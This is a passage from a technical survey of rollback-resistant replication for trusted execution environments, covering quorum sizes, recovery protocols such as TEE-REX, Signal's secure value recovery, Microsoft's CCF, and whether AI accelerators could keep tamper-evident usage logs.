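Protocols that tolerate *f* crashes typically need 2*f* + 1 nodes, and those that tolerate *f* Byzantine nodes need 3*f* + 1. *Chimera* compared the two group sizes using the same consensus software. The larger group performed about 10 percent worse when *f* was small and roughly 20 percent worse at *f* = 20, where it had 61 nodes instead of 41.

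### One node, two conversations

For some tasks, a node that can roll back is as harmful as a Byzantine one. Decentralized Thoughts shows this for agreement, in which all honest nodes must settle on a single value. The proof assumes that messages may be delayed arbitrarily long for an unknown period before delivery becomes reliable, so a slow node looks the same as a crashed one.

Suppose nodes A, B and C must agree on entry 101 of a usage log, and the group must keep working if any one of them fails. The owner has restarted the accelerator from entry 100 and now has two versions of entry 101, one recording heavy computing and the other an idle hour.

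1. The owner delays all messages between A and C. It gives B the heavy version and lets B communicate only with A.
2. To A and B, C appears to have crashed. They have to decide without it, so they accept the heavy version.
3. The owner restarts B in its original state, with no record of that decision.
4. The owner gives B the idle version and lets it communicate only with C. A now appears to have crashed, so B and C accept the idle version.

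A and C have made final decisions that contradict each other, although every node ran the correct code throughout. The same argument works if A, B and C are each a set of *f* nodes, so agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 nodes. With four nodes and *f* = 1, each decision requires three nodes. Any two sets of three share at least two nodes, and at most one of those can have rolled back.

### A new key at every start

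The attack works because C accepts the restarted B as the same node that talked to A. Decentralized Thoughts explains that 2*f* + 1 nodes are enough if a restarted node comes back with a new key, as in Nimble and CCF, and if all nodes and clients agree on which public keys currently belong to the group.

In the example, B returns after step 3 with a new key. C's list still contains the old key, so C no longer counts B's messages toward a decision. C cannot decide alone, so the attack causes a delay instead of a contradiction.

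B can rejoin only if the remaining members agree to add its new key. They can do this as long as at least *f* + 1 of them have kept running. If more than *f* restart at about the same time, the group halts unless an outside service can approve a new list of members. Everybody then has to trust that service. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot restore an old copy of a TEE's working memory, which would include the old key.

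### The size of a shared register

A usage log has a single writer, so, like ROTE's counter, it does not need agreement among nodes. It needs only a register, which is a value that clients can read and overwrite, with copies on several nodes. Keshavarzi and colleagues determined exactly how many nodes a reliable register requires when some of them restart or roll back. They assume that nodes always run the correct code, so their results do not cover an attacker who has extracted a key from a TEE.

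They use three limits:

- *k* is the largest number of faulty nodes. A node is faulty if it stops for good, never stops crashing, or rolls back at least once.
- *r* is the largest number of nodes that roll back, so it is at most *k*.
- *b* is the largest number of correct nodes that restart. These nodes get their latest saved state back and eventually stay up.

A register that is always safe and always answers its clients exists if and only if

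*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

When *k* = *r* = 1, one node may be faulty, and its fault may be a rollback. If *b* = 0, the formula gives three nodes. No correct node restarts, so any node that restarts must be the faulty one, and the group can ignore its later replies. Each update must reach two nodes, and each read needs replies from two nodes that have never restarted. At least one node takes part in both and still has the update in memory.

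If *b* = 1, the formula gives four. The group can no longer ignore every restarted node, because one node might have failed for good while another restarted for maintenance, leaving only one that had never restarted. With just three nodes, X, Y and Z, the owner can use this to hide an update:

1. The accelerator writes entry 500 to Y and Z, while the owner delays the message to X.
2. The owner restarts Z with an old file that ends at entry 499, and delays all messages from Y.
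3. A reader receives replies from X and Z, and both report 499.

The reader would have received the same replies if Y had failed before anyone wrote entry 500 and Z had restarted honestly. It would then have to return 499, the correct answer, so it returns 499 here too. With a fourth node, each update must reach three nodes, while a read still needs two that have never restarted. The three nodes and the two always overlap, and two nodes that have never restarted are always available.

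| Faulty nodes *k* | Of which roll back *r* | Correct nodes that restart *b* | Nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any number | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or more | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or more | 7 |

Once honest restarts are at least as common as rollbacks, a group needs as many nodes as it would if the rolled-back ones were Byzantine. The group is still faster because its reads and writes each take four message delays, whereas a Byzantine-tolerant register can need eight for a read.

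The formula assumes that every node has a disk. A group that keeps its state only in memory needs 2*k* + *b* + 1 nodes, which can be many more. With *k* = *r* = 1 and up to five honest restarts, a group needs four nodes if they save every update to disk, or eight if they keep state only in memory.

### When any node may roll back

A fixed limit on rollbacks is hard to justify if one party controls all the disks, because over several years that party could roll back every node in turn. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore also studied a model in which any number of nodes may roll back, as long as this does not happen too often. The group then needs

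*n* ≥ *d* + *c* + 1,

where *d* is the largest number of nodes that never come back for good, either because they stop permanently or because they never stop crashing. The other limit, *c*, is the largest number of nodes that crash at least once, including those *d*.

Their algorithm, TEE-REX, achieves this minimum without disks or hardware counters. It never returns a stale value, however many nodes restart. It also answers every request if at least *n* − *d* nodes eventually stay up and either at least *n* − *c* nodes never crash or any two crashes are more than 12 message delays apart. The second case requires *c* to be greater than *d*, but allows every node to restart and roll back repeatedly.

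For example, *d* = 1 and *c* = 3 give a group of five. Two nodes must keep running throughout, while the other three can restart in any pattern and one of them may never return. If restarts are always far enough apart, a group of four is enough, with *d* = 1 and *c* = 2. After one permanent failure, three nodes remain, and whenever one of them restarts, the other two can restore its state. A group of three would have only one node left to do this.

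If messages take at most 10 milliseconds, crashes must be at least 120 milliseconds apart. An honest operator who restarts machines one at a time will easily meet this requirement. A dishonest owner can restart them faster, but this only stalls the group.

### How a completed write can disappear

The hard part of TEE-REX is restoring a node's memory after a restart. The node cannot safely adopt the newest value that a quorum reports, and Keshavarzi and colleagues show why with three nodes, X, Y and Z. Each write needs two acknowledgements and each read needs two replies. All three nodes initially hold entry 499.

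1. The accelerator sends entry 500 to all three nodes. The message reaches Z first, and Z stores the entry and acknowledges it.
2. Z restarts and loses its memory. It requests the latest entry from X and Y, which both return 499 because the message has not reached them yet. Z adopts 499 and resumes work.
3. The message reaches Y, which stores entry 500 and acknowledges it.
4. The accelerator now has acknowledgements from Z and Y, so it treats the entry as recorded.
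5. The accelerator restarts and requests the latest entry. X and Z reply first, and both report 499.

A completed write was lost after one restart and some slow messages, even though Z rebuilt its memory from honest and accurate replies rather than from its disk. The mistake was to count Z's acknowledgement together with Y's, because Z had already lost the entry by the time Y stored it.

### Counting restarts

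TEE-REX detects such outdated acknowledgements by counting restarts. Each node has an incarnation number, which goes up every time the node restarts. Each node also keeps a crash vector, a list of the highest incarnation number it has seen for each node. Every acknowledgement includes both.

Suppose Z's incarnation number is 1 when it acknowledges entry 500. After Z restarts, its number is 2, and Z includes this number in its requests to X and Y. Y records the number in its crash vector before replying. When Y later acknowledges entry 500, its crash vector shows that Z is at incarnation 2. The accelerator compares this with the 1 on Z's acknowledgement, discards that acknowledgement and sends the entry to Z again. The write is complete only when the accelerator has two valid acknowledgements.

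This works because a restarting node needs replies from *d* + 1 nodes and a write needs acknowledgements from *n* − *d*, so at least one other node takes part in both. If that node stored the entry before it replied to Z, Z learned of the entry during recovery. If it replied to Z first, its later acknowledgement shows that Z has restarted.

A restarted node has also lost its own incarnation number. Earlier work on crash vectors relied on a hardware counter that survives restarts, which is the component that the accelerator lacks. TEE-REX keeps the numbers in the group instead:

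1. The restarted node marks its own state as stale. Until it has recovered, it does not answer reads or accept new entries.
2. It requests the highest incarnation number that it has previously proposed from *d* + 1 nodes and adds one.
3. It stores the new number as a proposal on *n* − *d* nodes, so that a second crash at this point cannot lead it to use the same number twice.
4. It adopts the number and stores it on *n* − *d* nodes again, this time as its actual incarnation number.
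5. It requests the current state from *d* + 1 nodes, adopts the newest entry, merges their crash vectors with its own and removes the stale mark.

A node marked as stale still stores other nodes' incarnation numbers. Otherwise, two nodes that restarted together could wait for each other forever. For example, in a group of five with *d* = 1, steps 3 and 4 need four nodes. If one node has failed permanently and two are recovering, only two others are fully working, so the recovering nodes have to help each other.

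ROTE and Engraft guard against the same problem by requiring the same quorum to respond in both rounds. TEE-REX replaces only the acknowledgements that have become invalid, so the writer does not have to start again if a node drops out partway through.

### Mistakes in earlier designs

Keshavarzi and colleagues found related errors in published designs, including the one behind TEEMS. In 2023, Dinis and colleagues had introduced a restart-rollback model, which relies on a TEE's ability to detect that it has just started. After a restart, a node marks its replies as suspicious until it has confirmed that its state is current. A read needs more replies when some are suspicious.

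The model has two limits. *M* is the largest number of nodes that may roll back, and *F* is the largest number that may be unreachable at once. If *s* of the replies are suspicious, the sizes are

group: max(*M*, *F*) + *F* + 1

write quorum: max(*M*, *F*) + 1

read quorum: *F* + min(*s*, *M*) + 1.

Each record in TEEMS contains the encryption key and authentication code of one stored object, so a client that fetches the record can recognize an outdated object. In their tests, Dinis and colleagues used seven nodes with *M* = 4 and *F* = 2. Each write had to reach five nodes, while a read needed only three replies if none was suspicious. They recommend setting *M* to at least the number of nodes any single administrator controls. This rules out a group that belongs entirely to one untrusted owner, because the group must be larger than *M*.

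The model also allows higher throughput than treating every node as potentially Byzantine. In tests with *M* = *F* = 2, a register built on the model handled about 200,000 reads or 110,000 writes a second, the same as a version with no rollback protection. A Byzantine-tolerant version reached about 30,000 reads or 2,000 writes a second.

The error is in how a node stops being suspicious. With *M* = *F* = 2, there are five nodes, and both writes and ordinary reads need three of them.

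1. Node 1 starts to write a new value. Node 2 stores it and sends an acknowledgement.
2. Node 2 restarts with an old file. It contacts nodes 3, 4 and 5, which have not received the new value, and concludes that its old state is current. It stops marking its replies as suspicious.
3. The new value reaches nodes 1 and 3. Together with node 2's earlier acknowledgement, that makes three, so the write is complete.
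4. A reader contacts nodes 2, 4 and 5. None of them is suspicious, so three replies are enough, and all three contain the old value.

If node 2 had continued to mark its replies, the reader would have needed four replies, and any four of the five nodes include node 1 or node 3. So the quorum sizes are sound in this case, and the fault is in the recovery step. The example follows the recovery procedure in the paper by Dinis and colleagues and is short enough to check by hand, so it would be difficult to dispute. They do not appear to have published a response. Their throughput tests involved no restarts, so the figures still apply to ordinary operation, although a corrected version would have to send extra information with each acknowledgement.

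A 2008 register by Rachid Guerraoui and others has a different flaw. It treats a restarted node as up to date once the node has accepted any write, but that write may be an old message that the network delivered late. According to Keshavarzi and colleagues, Ellis Michael and others found in 2017 that several practical versions of two consensus protocols, Paxos and viewstamped replication, also recovered unsafely.

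TEE-REX comes with a detailed written proof, but Dinis and colleagues had also published one, so a written proof may not be enough. A verifier who intends to rely on such a protocol has good reason to ask for a computer-checked proof, like the one Nimble has for its core protocol.

### When every node restarts at once

TEE-REX does not guarantee an answer after a power cut stops the whole group, because no node has kept running and the crashes are not spaced apart. Every node marks itself as stale and waits for replies from *d* + 1 nodes that are not stale. There are none, so the group never recovers, though it also never accepts an old log.

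No program can solve this using volatile memory alone. Suppose that in one case the power fails when a log is at entry 100. In another, the log reaches entry 500 before the power fails, and the owner then restores every disk to its contents at entry 100. When the machines restart, their memories are blank and their disks hold the same data in both cases. A program will therefore either resume in both cases, accepting a stale log in the second, or refuse to resume in both, even though the log in the first is current.

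The group therefore needs something that the power cut did not erase and the owner cannot rewrite, such as nodes in other places. Suppose four nodes share a building, and at most one of them fails to come back after an outage. Then *d* = 1 and *c* = 4, so TEE-REX needs six nodes, two of which must run elsewhere without interruption. Each update must reach five of the six, so at least one of the two outside nodes has the latest entry.

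Disks can also help if different parties control them. The static formula gives a group of four for *k* = *r* = 1, however many honest nodes restart. Each node saves an update to its own disk before acknowledging it, and both reads and writes need three nodes. Every read therefore includes at least two nodes that took part in the latest write, so if one has rolled back, another still has the latest entry. All four can lose power at once and recover without help, as long as no more than one party restores an old disk. The extra disk writes would add very little load for a log with one entry an hour.

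The same arrangement gives no protection if one owner controls all four disks. Every node could then roll back, so *k* and *r* would both equal *n*, and no group size would satisfy the formula. The remaining option is for an outsider to approve the restart, as in Nimble's disaster recovery.

### Replication protocols built for restarts

Recent consensus protocols for TEEs treat restarts as normal. As with a register, their designers must work out how a node returns and how many nodes can be missing.

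*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026), a pair of protocols, uses a group of 2(*f* + *u*) + 1 machines. The attacker controls the ordinary software on at most *f* machines and can roll back or clone their TEEs, but cannot break into the TEEs themselves. At most *u* additional TEEs may be down at the same time. With *f* = *u* = 1, the group has five machines.

A TEE that restarts generates a random number as its new identity and sends the group a request to join. The group votes on this request as it does on a client's transaction. Approval takes effect at the start of the next session, which is a fixed series of voting rounds. The group accepts only one identity per machine in each session, so an old clone cannot vote alongside the new TEE.

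As with TEE-REX, an attacker can stall the group by restarting machines faster than they can rejoin. Decouchant and colleagues estimate that rejoining takes at most 0.12 to 0.14 seconds in a group of seven, but 13 to 40 seconds in a group of 41. A larger group tolerates more missing machines at once but takes much longer to readmit them.

Pallas also has a procedure for when too many TEEs, or even all of them, have restarted. The ordinary software on the machines still has the saved history and runs a vote on a new list of TEEs. This requires *u* ≥ *f* and signed replies from 2*f* + *u* + 1 machines. The procedure is consistent with the limit on memory-only groups because it relies on most machines having honest operators who kept their data. An owner who ran all the machines could supply the same outdated history from each one. The published tests do not cover this procedure.

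Decouchant and colleagues compared the overhead of extra nodes with that of a distributed counter. They tested Pallas on Amazon's cloud against two versions of its underlying protocol, one with 3*f* + 1 nodes and one that used ROTE for every update. No machine restarted in these runs.

| Locations | Data per transaction | Throughput of the 3*f* + 1 version | Throughput of the ROTE version |
|---|---|---|---|
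| Europe | none | 33% below Pallas | 41% below Pallas |
| Europe | 256 bytes | 45% below | 24% below |
| Worldwide | none | 50% below | 52% below |
| Worldwide | 256 bytes | 63% below | 29% below |

With small messages, ROTE's additional rounds slow the system slightly more than the additional nodes do. With larger messages, the additional nodes slow it much more than the rounds do, probably because the leader has to send every block to all of them. A usage log sends very little data, so it resembles the cases in the first and third rows.

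In a second set of tests, machines restarted and rejoined. When three of seven machines rejoined in every session, Pallas lost 13 percent of its throughput, and its latency rose from 29 to 34 milliseconds. When 20 of 41 rejoined, it lost 69 percent, and its latency rose from 633 milliseconds to 1.9 seconds. These percentages are more reliable than the paper's starting throughput for the larger group, 68,000 operations a second, which is hard to reconcile with blocks of 400 transactions that take 633 milliseconds each. No machine behaved maliciously in any of these runs (*f* = 0).

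*Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) describes NxBFT, which has no leader and tolerates corruption of a minority of the nodes. It keeps working however long messages take, but initial setup and recovery may not finish unless the network eventually becomes reliable.

Protocols of this type depend on reliable broadcast, which ensures that if one honest node accepts a message, all honest nodes eventually do. A TEE that restarts can safely resume such a broadcast only if all *n* nodes take part in its recovery, because its last message before the crash may have reached only one other node. If the TEE recovered without that node, it could reuse the message's number for different content, and two nodes would accept conflicting messages. One unreachable node can therefore prevent another from returning, even in a group that otherwise needs only a majority to work.

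Decentralized Thoughts refers readers to 2025 work by Niu and others, apparently the protocol Achilles, for a formal treatment of restarts. According to Decouchant and colleagues, Achilles uses 2*f* + 1 machines, and a restarted machine recovers with help from *f* + 1 others. They say Achilles assumes each machine runs only one copy of its TEE but does not enforce this. In their restart tests, their version of Achilles slowed down far more than Pallas. They attribute this to waiting times after a leader crashed.

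*Chimera*, which shares several authors with Achilles, describes another drawback. A restarted machine can copy the log from the others, but they have no record of how it voted in the current leader's term. To avoid voting twice in that term, the machine skips ahead several terms and may be unavailable until the rest of the group catches up.

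## Which systems use such groups in practice, and what do they show?

Signal, the messaging service from the PIN example, uses such a group to protect the recovery keys of millions of users, and Microsoft sells a ledger service built on another. Both organizations have had to decide who may add a node, how to update the trusted code, and what to do when most of the nodes are gone.

### Counting PIN guesses in memory

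Signal's servers cannot read users' messages, so a user who loses a phone also loses the keys to the message history. A service called secure value recovery lets the user get the keys back with a PIN, though a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values.

The rollback that Angel and colleagues described works only if the guess count is stored on disk. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* that the real service never writes the count to disk. Every node keeps the whole database in enclave memory, and a replacement for a failed node copies the data from the others.

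This leaves an attacker with physical access, who could insert a device between the processor and its memory modules and put back the earlier contents of individual memory pages. Nimble and Engraft do not defend against this. The first version of Signal's service used ordinary Raft, which such an attacker can defeat by rolling back the leader:

1. A guess arrives. The leader records it as entry 500, the other nodes copy the entry, and the leader answers the guess.
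2. The attacker restores the leader's memory from before the guess and submits a different PIN.
3. The leader records the new guess as entry 500 in the same term. The other nodes identify an entry only by its number and term, so they accept it, and the count does not rise.

Signal's modified Raft adds a hash chain to the log, which lets the other nodes distinguish the two versions of entry 500 and refuse the second. The attacker could still roll back one node and hold an election among nodes that missed the first guess. To prevent this, Connell and colleagues enlarged the quorum. If *s* is the largest number of nodes that an attacker can roll back at once, a group of *n* needs

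*q* = ⌊(*n* + *s*)/2⌋ + 1.

Signal's production groups have *n* = 7 and *s* = 2, which gives a quorum of five. Any two quorums share at least three nodes, so at least one shared node still has its memory intact. Two nodes can crash without stopping the group. ROTE's formula also gives a group size of seven for two compromised and two unreachable nodes.

Updates also take a second round of messages. Once a quorum has an entry, the leader asks the nodes to promise never to delete it, and the entry is final only when a quorum has promised. Connell and colleagues proved by hand, from a formal specification, that this protocol is safe, but did not prove that it always makes progress.

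An attacker might roll back only the memory page that holds one user's guess count, without changing the log. Each node therefore keeps a Merkle tree over both the log and the database, which is a tree of hashes whose root changes if anything below it changes. Before counting a guess, the node checks that the log entry and the user's record match the same root.

This check assumes that an attacker can replace only whole pages. Some newer processors encrypt memory in 16-byte pieces, which may allow an attacker to replace less than a page. Connell and colleagues describe an additional defense and estimate that it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds per request, but they did not include it in the implementation they tested.

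### Separate groups on different hardware

All seven nodes in one of Signal's groups run in the same cloud on the same type of TEE. A flaw in that TEE could expose all of them, and adding more of the same machines would not help. The third version of the service, SVR3, therefore uses three groups, one on Intel SGX in Microsoft's Azure, one on AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud, and one on Nitro enclaves in Amazon's cloud.

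The groups never communicate with one another, and each holds a different random key for the user. The phone sends each group a disguised form of the PIN, and the group applies its key without learning the PIN or whether it is correct. The phone needs all three responses to reconstruct the secret. After a fixed number of requests, each group erases its key for that user.

An attacker who controls two groups still needs the third, which will answer only the permitted number of times. In general, with *n* groups, *t* of them compromised and a limit of *u* requests per group, Connell and colleagues show that an attacker gets at most

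⌊*nu*/(*t* + 1)⌋

guesses. With *n* = 3 and *t* = 2, this is simply *u*. An attacker who controlled all three groups would still have to search for the PIN, but a four-digit PIN would not take long to find.

But an outage in any one cloud stops recovery for everybody. If Signal planned for only one compromised group, two answers would be enough, and recovery would still work during an outage in one cloud. With a limit of ten requests per group, however, an attacker could make 15 guesses instead of ten. Signal chose security over availability. This is usually acceptable for its users because a working phone keeps its own copy of the secret and can store it again in a new group, so only people who lose their phones before then are affected. An outage would immediately affect an accelerator that had to wait for three groups before each log entry.

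In tests with five nodes per group, spread over several regions, storing a secret in all three groups took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovery took almost the same time. Waiting for the servers took about 70 percent of this time, and remote attestation took most of the rest. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year.

When Connell and colleagues published their paper in July 2024, the modified Raft was already in production in SVR2, a transitional version that used one type of hardware. Signal was still deploying the full three-cloud system. Signal does not appear to have published anything since then about which groups are running. In July 2025, it added a component called SecureValueRecoveryBController to its server code, so the service has probably changed since the paper.

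### Who approves new nodes and new code

Signal's groups replace failed nodes automatically. If the leader receives no message from a node for a set time, it demotes that node and promotes a spare. A new node can join only if remote attestation shows that it runs the same code as the existing ones. The Signal app also contains a list of accepted server code and settings, including the value of *s*, and connects only to servers that match the list.

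Because of the same-code rule, a group cannot pass its data to a group with newer code. Signal instead releases a version of the app that accepts the new code. The app stores its secret in the new group, first recovering it from the old group if the phone no longer has it. A release takes about 90 days to reach all users, and Signal runs both groups during that time. Users therefore control the move, and an administrator cannot install altered code without their involvement. The method suits Signal because each client holds the data it needs to move.

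In Microsoft's CCF, which runs a whole replicated service inside TEEs, a consortium of members votes on these decisions. *Confidential Consortium Framework* separates the members, who control the service, from the operators, who run the machines. The members might be banks that share a payment database on a cloud provider's computers. A program called the constitution defines the changes that members can make and the votes each one requires.

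Suppose five banks want to update the trusted code. One signs a proposal to add the new code's hash to the approved list, and the others sign ballots. Under the default constitution, the proposal passes with three votes. Nodes can then prove through remote attestation that they run the new code, and ask to join. CCF stores the proposals and ballots unencrypted in its ledger, so an auditor can see who approved each change.

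Members can write different rules, such as a veto for certain members or permission for one operator to replace nodes without a vote. They can also amend the constitution by vote. The protection therefore depends heavily on who the members are and what rules they accept, because an operator that controlled enough votes could approve its own code.

While the set of nodes is changing, CCF requires a majority of each set, old and new, for every decision. This lets the two sets share members, whereas Nimble's procedure requires a completely new set.

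Every CCF node holds the service's private key, so an attacker who extracted the key from a single node's TEE could impersonate the service, no matter how the members had voted.

### Restarting after most nodes are gone

A CCF service stops if it loses a majority of its nodes. Unlike Nimble, it has an established recovery procedure, which requires both the operators and the members:

1. The operators start new nodes from the surviving ledger files and compare how far each ledger extends. In an example from Microsoft, one node's last signed entry is number 243 and another's is 203, so the operators continue with the first.
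2. The new service restores the public part of the ledger and creates a new identity key.
3. The members vote on whether to open the service. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, their proposal must name both the old and the new identity, which helps to prevent forks.
4. Members submit their recovery shares. These are pieces of a key that unlocks the private data, and any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to rebuild it. Fewer than *k* reveal nothing.
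5. The nodes decrypt the private data, and users can connect again.

The procedure can work from a single copy of the ledger, but that copy may lack the latest committed entries. The operators supply the files, and members cannot tell from the files alone whether a longer ledger existed. Every user can tell from the new identity that a recovery took place and that entries may be missing. A user who kept a receipt for a missing entry can then prove the loss.

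An operator therefore cannot restore the full service secretly or without the members' help. The members must keep their shares safe indefinitely, because if too many of them lose their shares, the private data are permanently lost.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* is the basis of Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-evident record-keeping service. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists the ledger as generally available. Microsoft is withdrawing a second product, Azure Managed CCF, and recommends that its customers move to the ledger.

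### Protecting programs without changing them

Developers have to write or adapt their programs for CCF and Nimble. Rollbaccine, a 2025 research prototype, instead sits between the file system and the disk in Linux, so it can protect any program that saves data in the ordinary way. It runs in a TEE on a primary machine, which also runs the program, and on one or more backups.

Rollbaccine encrypts each block of data before writing it to disk and keeps a hash of the block in TEE memory. It also sends every write to the backups. To save time, it waits for them to confirm only when the program has asked for data to be safe on disk before continuing, as a database does when it completes a payment. It sends other writes in the background. Programs must already cope with losing these, since an ordinary disk may lose them in a power failure.

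After a restart, Rollbaccine's primary gets the latest hashes from a backup and checks its entire disk against them. If the operator has restored old blocks, Rollbaccine replaces them with the backup's copies. ROTE can only reject an old file, because its group stores a number instead of the data. If the group kept a full copy of a usage log, a verifier could detect missing entries and recover them.

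Rollbaccine's default setup has two machines and tolerates the failure of one, but it stops until somebody starts a replacement. Adding backups can keep it running through failures, with up to 2*f* + 1 machines for *f* failures. Rollbaccine assumes that the TEEs are sound and that machines fail independently. A provider that attacked all the machines at once could destroy the data, but the program would not continue from an old disk.

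As in CCF, every restarted machine needs a new identity. The CCF service that keeps Rollbaccine's list of members can support many Rollbaccine groups, and the machines contact it only during recovery.

Rollbaccine's designers tested it on AMD machines in Azure with one backup. They compared it with an unprotected local disk:

| Program | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | 15% lower | 19% higher |
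| HDFS file system | at most 5% lower | not reported separately |
| Simulated mail server | 71% lower | 2.7 times as high |
| Simulated web server | about the same | about the same |

The mail server was slow because it required confirmation after every fourth operation. The disk was not the main bottleneck in the PostgreSQL and HDFS tests, so these results may understate the slowdown for programs that depend more on disk speed. By comparison, Azure's own replicated disks, which do not prevent rollback, reduced PostgreSQL's throughput by 35 percent.

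Recovery took much longer than in the systems that protect only a counter. Transferring the hashes took 11 seconds, and checking a 600-gigabyte disk then took about 395 seconds. The primary was out of service for almost 18 minutes, including the time Azure needed to restart the machine. A log with hourly entries could tolerate that outage, and its files would be far smaller.

### Going back on purpose

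All of these systems treat a return to old data as an attack, but operators sometimes have good reason to go back, for example when a new software release crashes or contains a security flaw. Ordinary deployment tools let them reinstall an earlier release, but may overwrite the record of the release it replaces. If they do, a later investigator cannot tell a legitimate repair from an attack.

Rebound, the system in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, records a return to old software as a new version. If version 5 fails and the operator wants version 3 back, Rebound creates version 6 with the contents of version 3, a pointer to its origin and the operator's stated reason. Version 5 remains in the history.

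A trusted program called the reference monitor approves and records each change. It keeps the versions, restore points and audit log in append-only hash trees. It then seals a combined hash of all three with the current value of a monotonic counter. Both the list of permitted versions and the software must match the latest combined hash.

Without this protection, an attacker could roll back the list instead of the software. If the operator had withdrawn release 2 because of a flaw, the attacker could present an older list that still allowed release 2 and trick an administrator into restoring it. Rebound marks a withdrawn release with a permanent entry, called a tombstone, and the monitor will not restore that release.

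Rebound still needs an external counter, such as a TPM or a counter service. A group like ROTE's could in principle supply it. After a crash, the monitor raises the counter by two, which invalidates any half-finished change that an attacker might have prepared for the next value.

In tests with three software projects, restoring an earlier release took about 20 seconds, and Rebound accounted for less than one second of that. With a history of about 100 releases, each change took 0.5 to 1 second per file or other object. This is fast enough for software releases but too slow for a busy database.

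The evidence for Rebound's security is weaker than first described. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* announced a formal proof in its November 2025 abstract, but a later version describes the analysis as informal. An authorized insider can still order a harmful rollback, though not hide it. The paper suggests requiring two of three people to approve sensitive changes, but leaves such rules to future work.

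A usage log never needs to be rolled back, but an accelerator's owner might have to restore an earlier version of the measuring software after a faulty update. The log should record that change. The verifier would also need a say in which versions are withdrawn, because otherwise an owner could restore a version with a known flaw and use it to falsify new entries.

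## Could a data center's own accelerators form the group?

Signal runs its groups in three companies' clouds, and CCF lets several organizations vote on changes to a service. A data center with 10,000 accelerators would have enough nodes without outside partners, but all of those chips belong to the party whose computing they would record.

Collusion between the chips and their owner could take two forms. In the first, the owner coordinates the nodes from outside by controlling their power, network, location and physical surroundings, while each node still runs the correct code and reports whatever value its memory holds. In the second, nodes give false answers on the owner's behalf, which requires the owner to extract their keys or replace their trusted code. ROTE and Nimble assume that operators can coordinate nodes from outside, so their protocols need enough uncompromised nodes but not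 an honest owner.

Suppose 21 accelerators form a group with a quorum of 11, and the owner splits the network with 11 chips on one side and 10 on the other. The larger side keeps accepting entries and the smaller side stops, so only one history can grow. Now suppose the owner has extracted one chip's key. The owner can split the other 20 chips into two sets of 10 and use the stolen key with both. Each side then reaches 11 signatures, so the owner can build two different logs.

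A larger quorum prevents this but makes the group easier to stop:

| Quorum *q* in a group of 21 | Minimum overlap | Compromised nodes tolerated | Nodes that can be down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 14 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 17 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 1 |

Honest maintenance limits how large the quorum can be. If the data center has ten equal halls and the 21 members are spread over them at random, shutting down one hall has about a 5 percent chance of stopping a group with a quorum of 17, and about a 0.06 percent chance with a quorum of 14. An honest owner could replace the group before planned work, but not before an unexpected failure.

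### What current accelerators provide

Nvidia publishes few details of its confidential-computing mode, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from driver code, patents and experiments. The chip has small security processors separate from the units that run AI models. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, and only one of these processors can read it. The chip derives a second key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, and uses that key to sign attestation reports. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia, queries an Nvidia server to see whether any have been revoked, and compares the reported measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

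The same secret and firmware presumably produce the same signing key at every start, so this key cannot show that a chip has restarted. A node would have to generate a new random key at each start, as Nimble's endorsers do, and use the permanent key only to certify the new one.

The node's code could run on one of the accelerator's security processors. These run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia would have to write or approve the code. Alternatively, the node could run in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, as Nimble's endorsers do on AMD hardware. The H100's confidential mode already requires such a virtual machine.

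Under this arrangement, an owner that uses its own accelerators could load a virtual machine that keeps no usage log. Confidential computing protects a customer's virtual machine from the company that operates the server, but here the owner is both customer and operator. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine also has full authority to configure the accelerator. To prevent unlogged use, the verifier would have to check the virtual machine's code by remote attestation, and the accelerator would have to refuse work from any other code.

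The H100 can store its confidential-mode setting in a rewritable memory chip attached to it. A counter stored there would survive a power cut. But that memory is outside the processor, so it might have the same weakness as Intel's old counters on the motherboard.

Caliptra is an open design for the security block inside data center chips. According to its publisher, CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra stores measurements of the chip's code, reports them in signed attestations, and reserves 128 fuse bits for the firmware's version number. Those are far too few bits to count log entries.

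Newer products extend this protection to more chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, along with Blackwell and Rubin. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. This encryption would add little to a counter protocol, because a log position is not secret and its signature already protects it from changes. Attesting dozens of chips in a rack as one system is still a challenge, according to a talk description from the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). A single rack would also be a poor place for a whole group, because its members could easily lose power together.

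No vendor appears to document a service in which accelerators store counters for one another. The closest proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as a separate guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for authenticated communication between these processors so they can enforce rules on work split across many accelerators. Designers could add a counter protocol to such a system.

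| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Unique key in each accelerator's fuses | Documented for the H100 |
| Signed attestation of firmware | Documented for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin |
| Encrypted links among all chips in a rack | Announced for Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| Tamper-evident usage log | Absent from current commercial accelerators, according to Monfared and colleagues |
| Authenticated messages between guarantee processors | Proposed |
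| Counters held by other accelerators | No documented product |

### Restarting nodes or cutting them off

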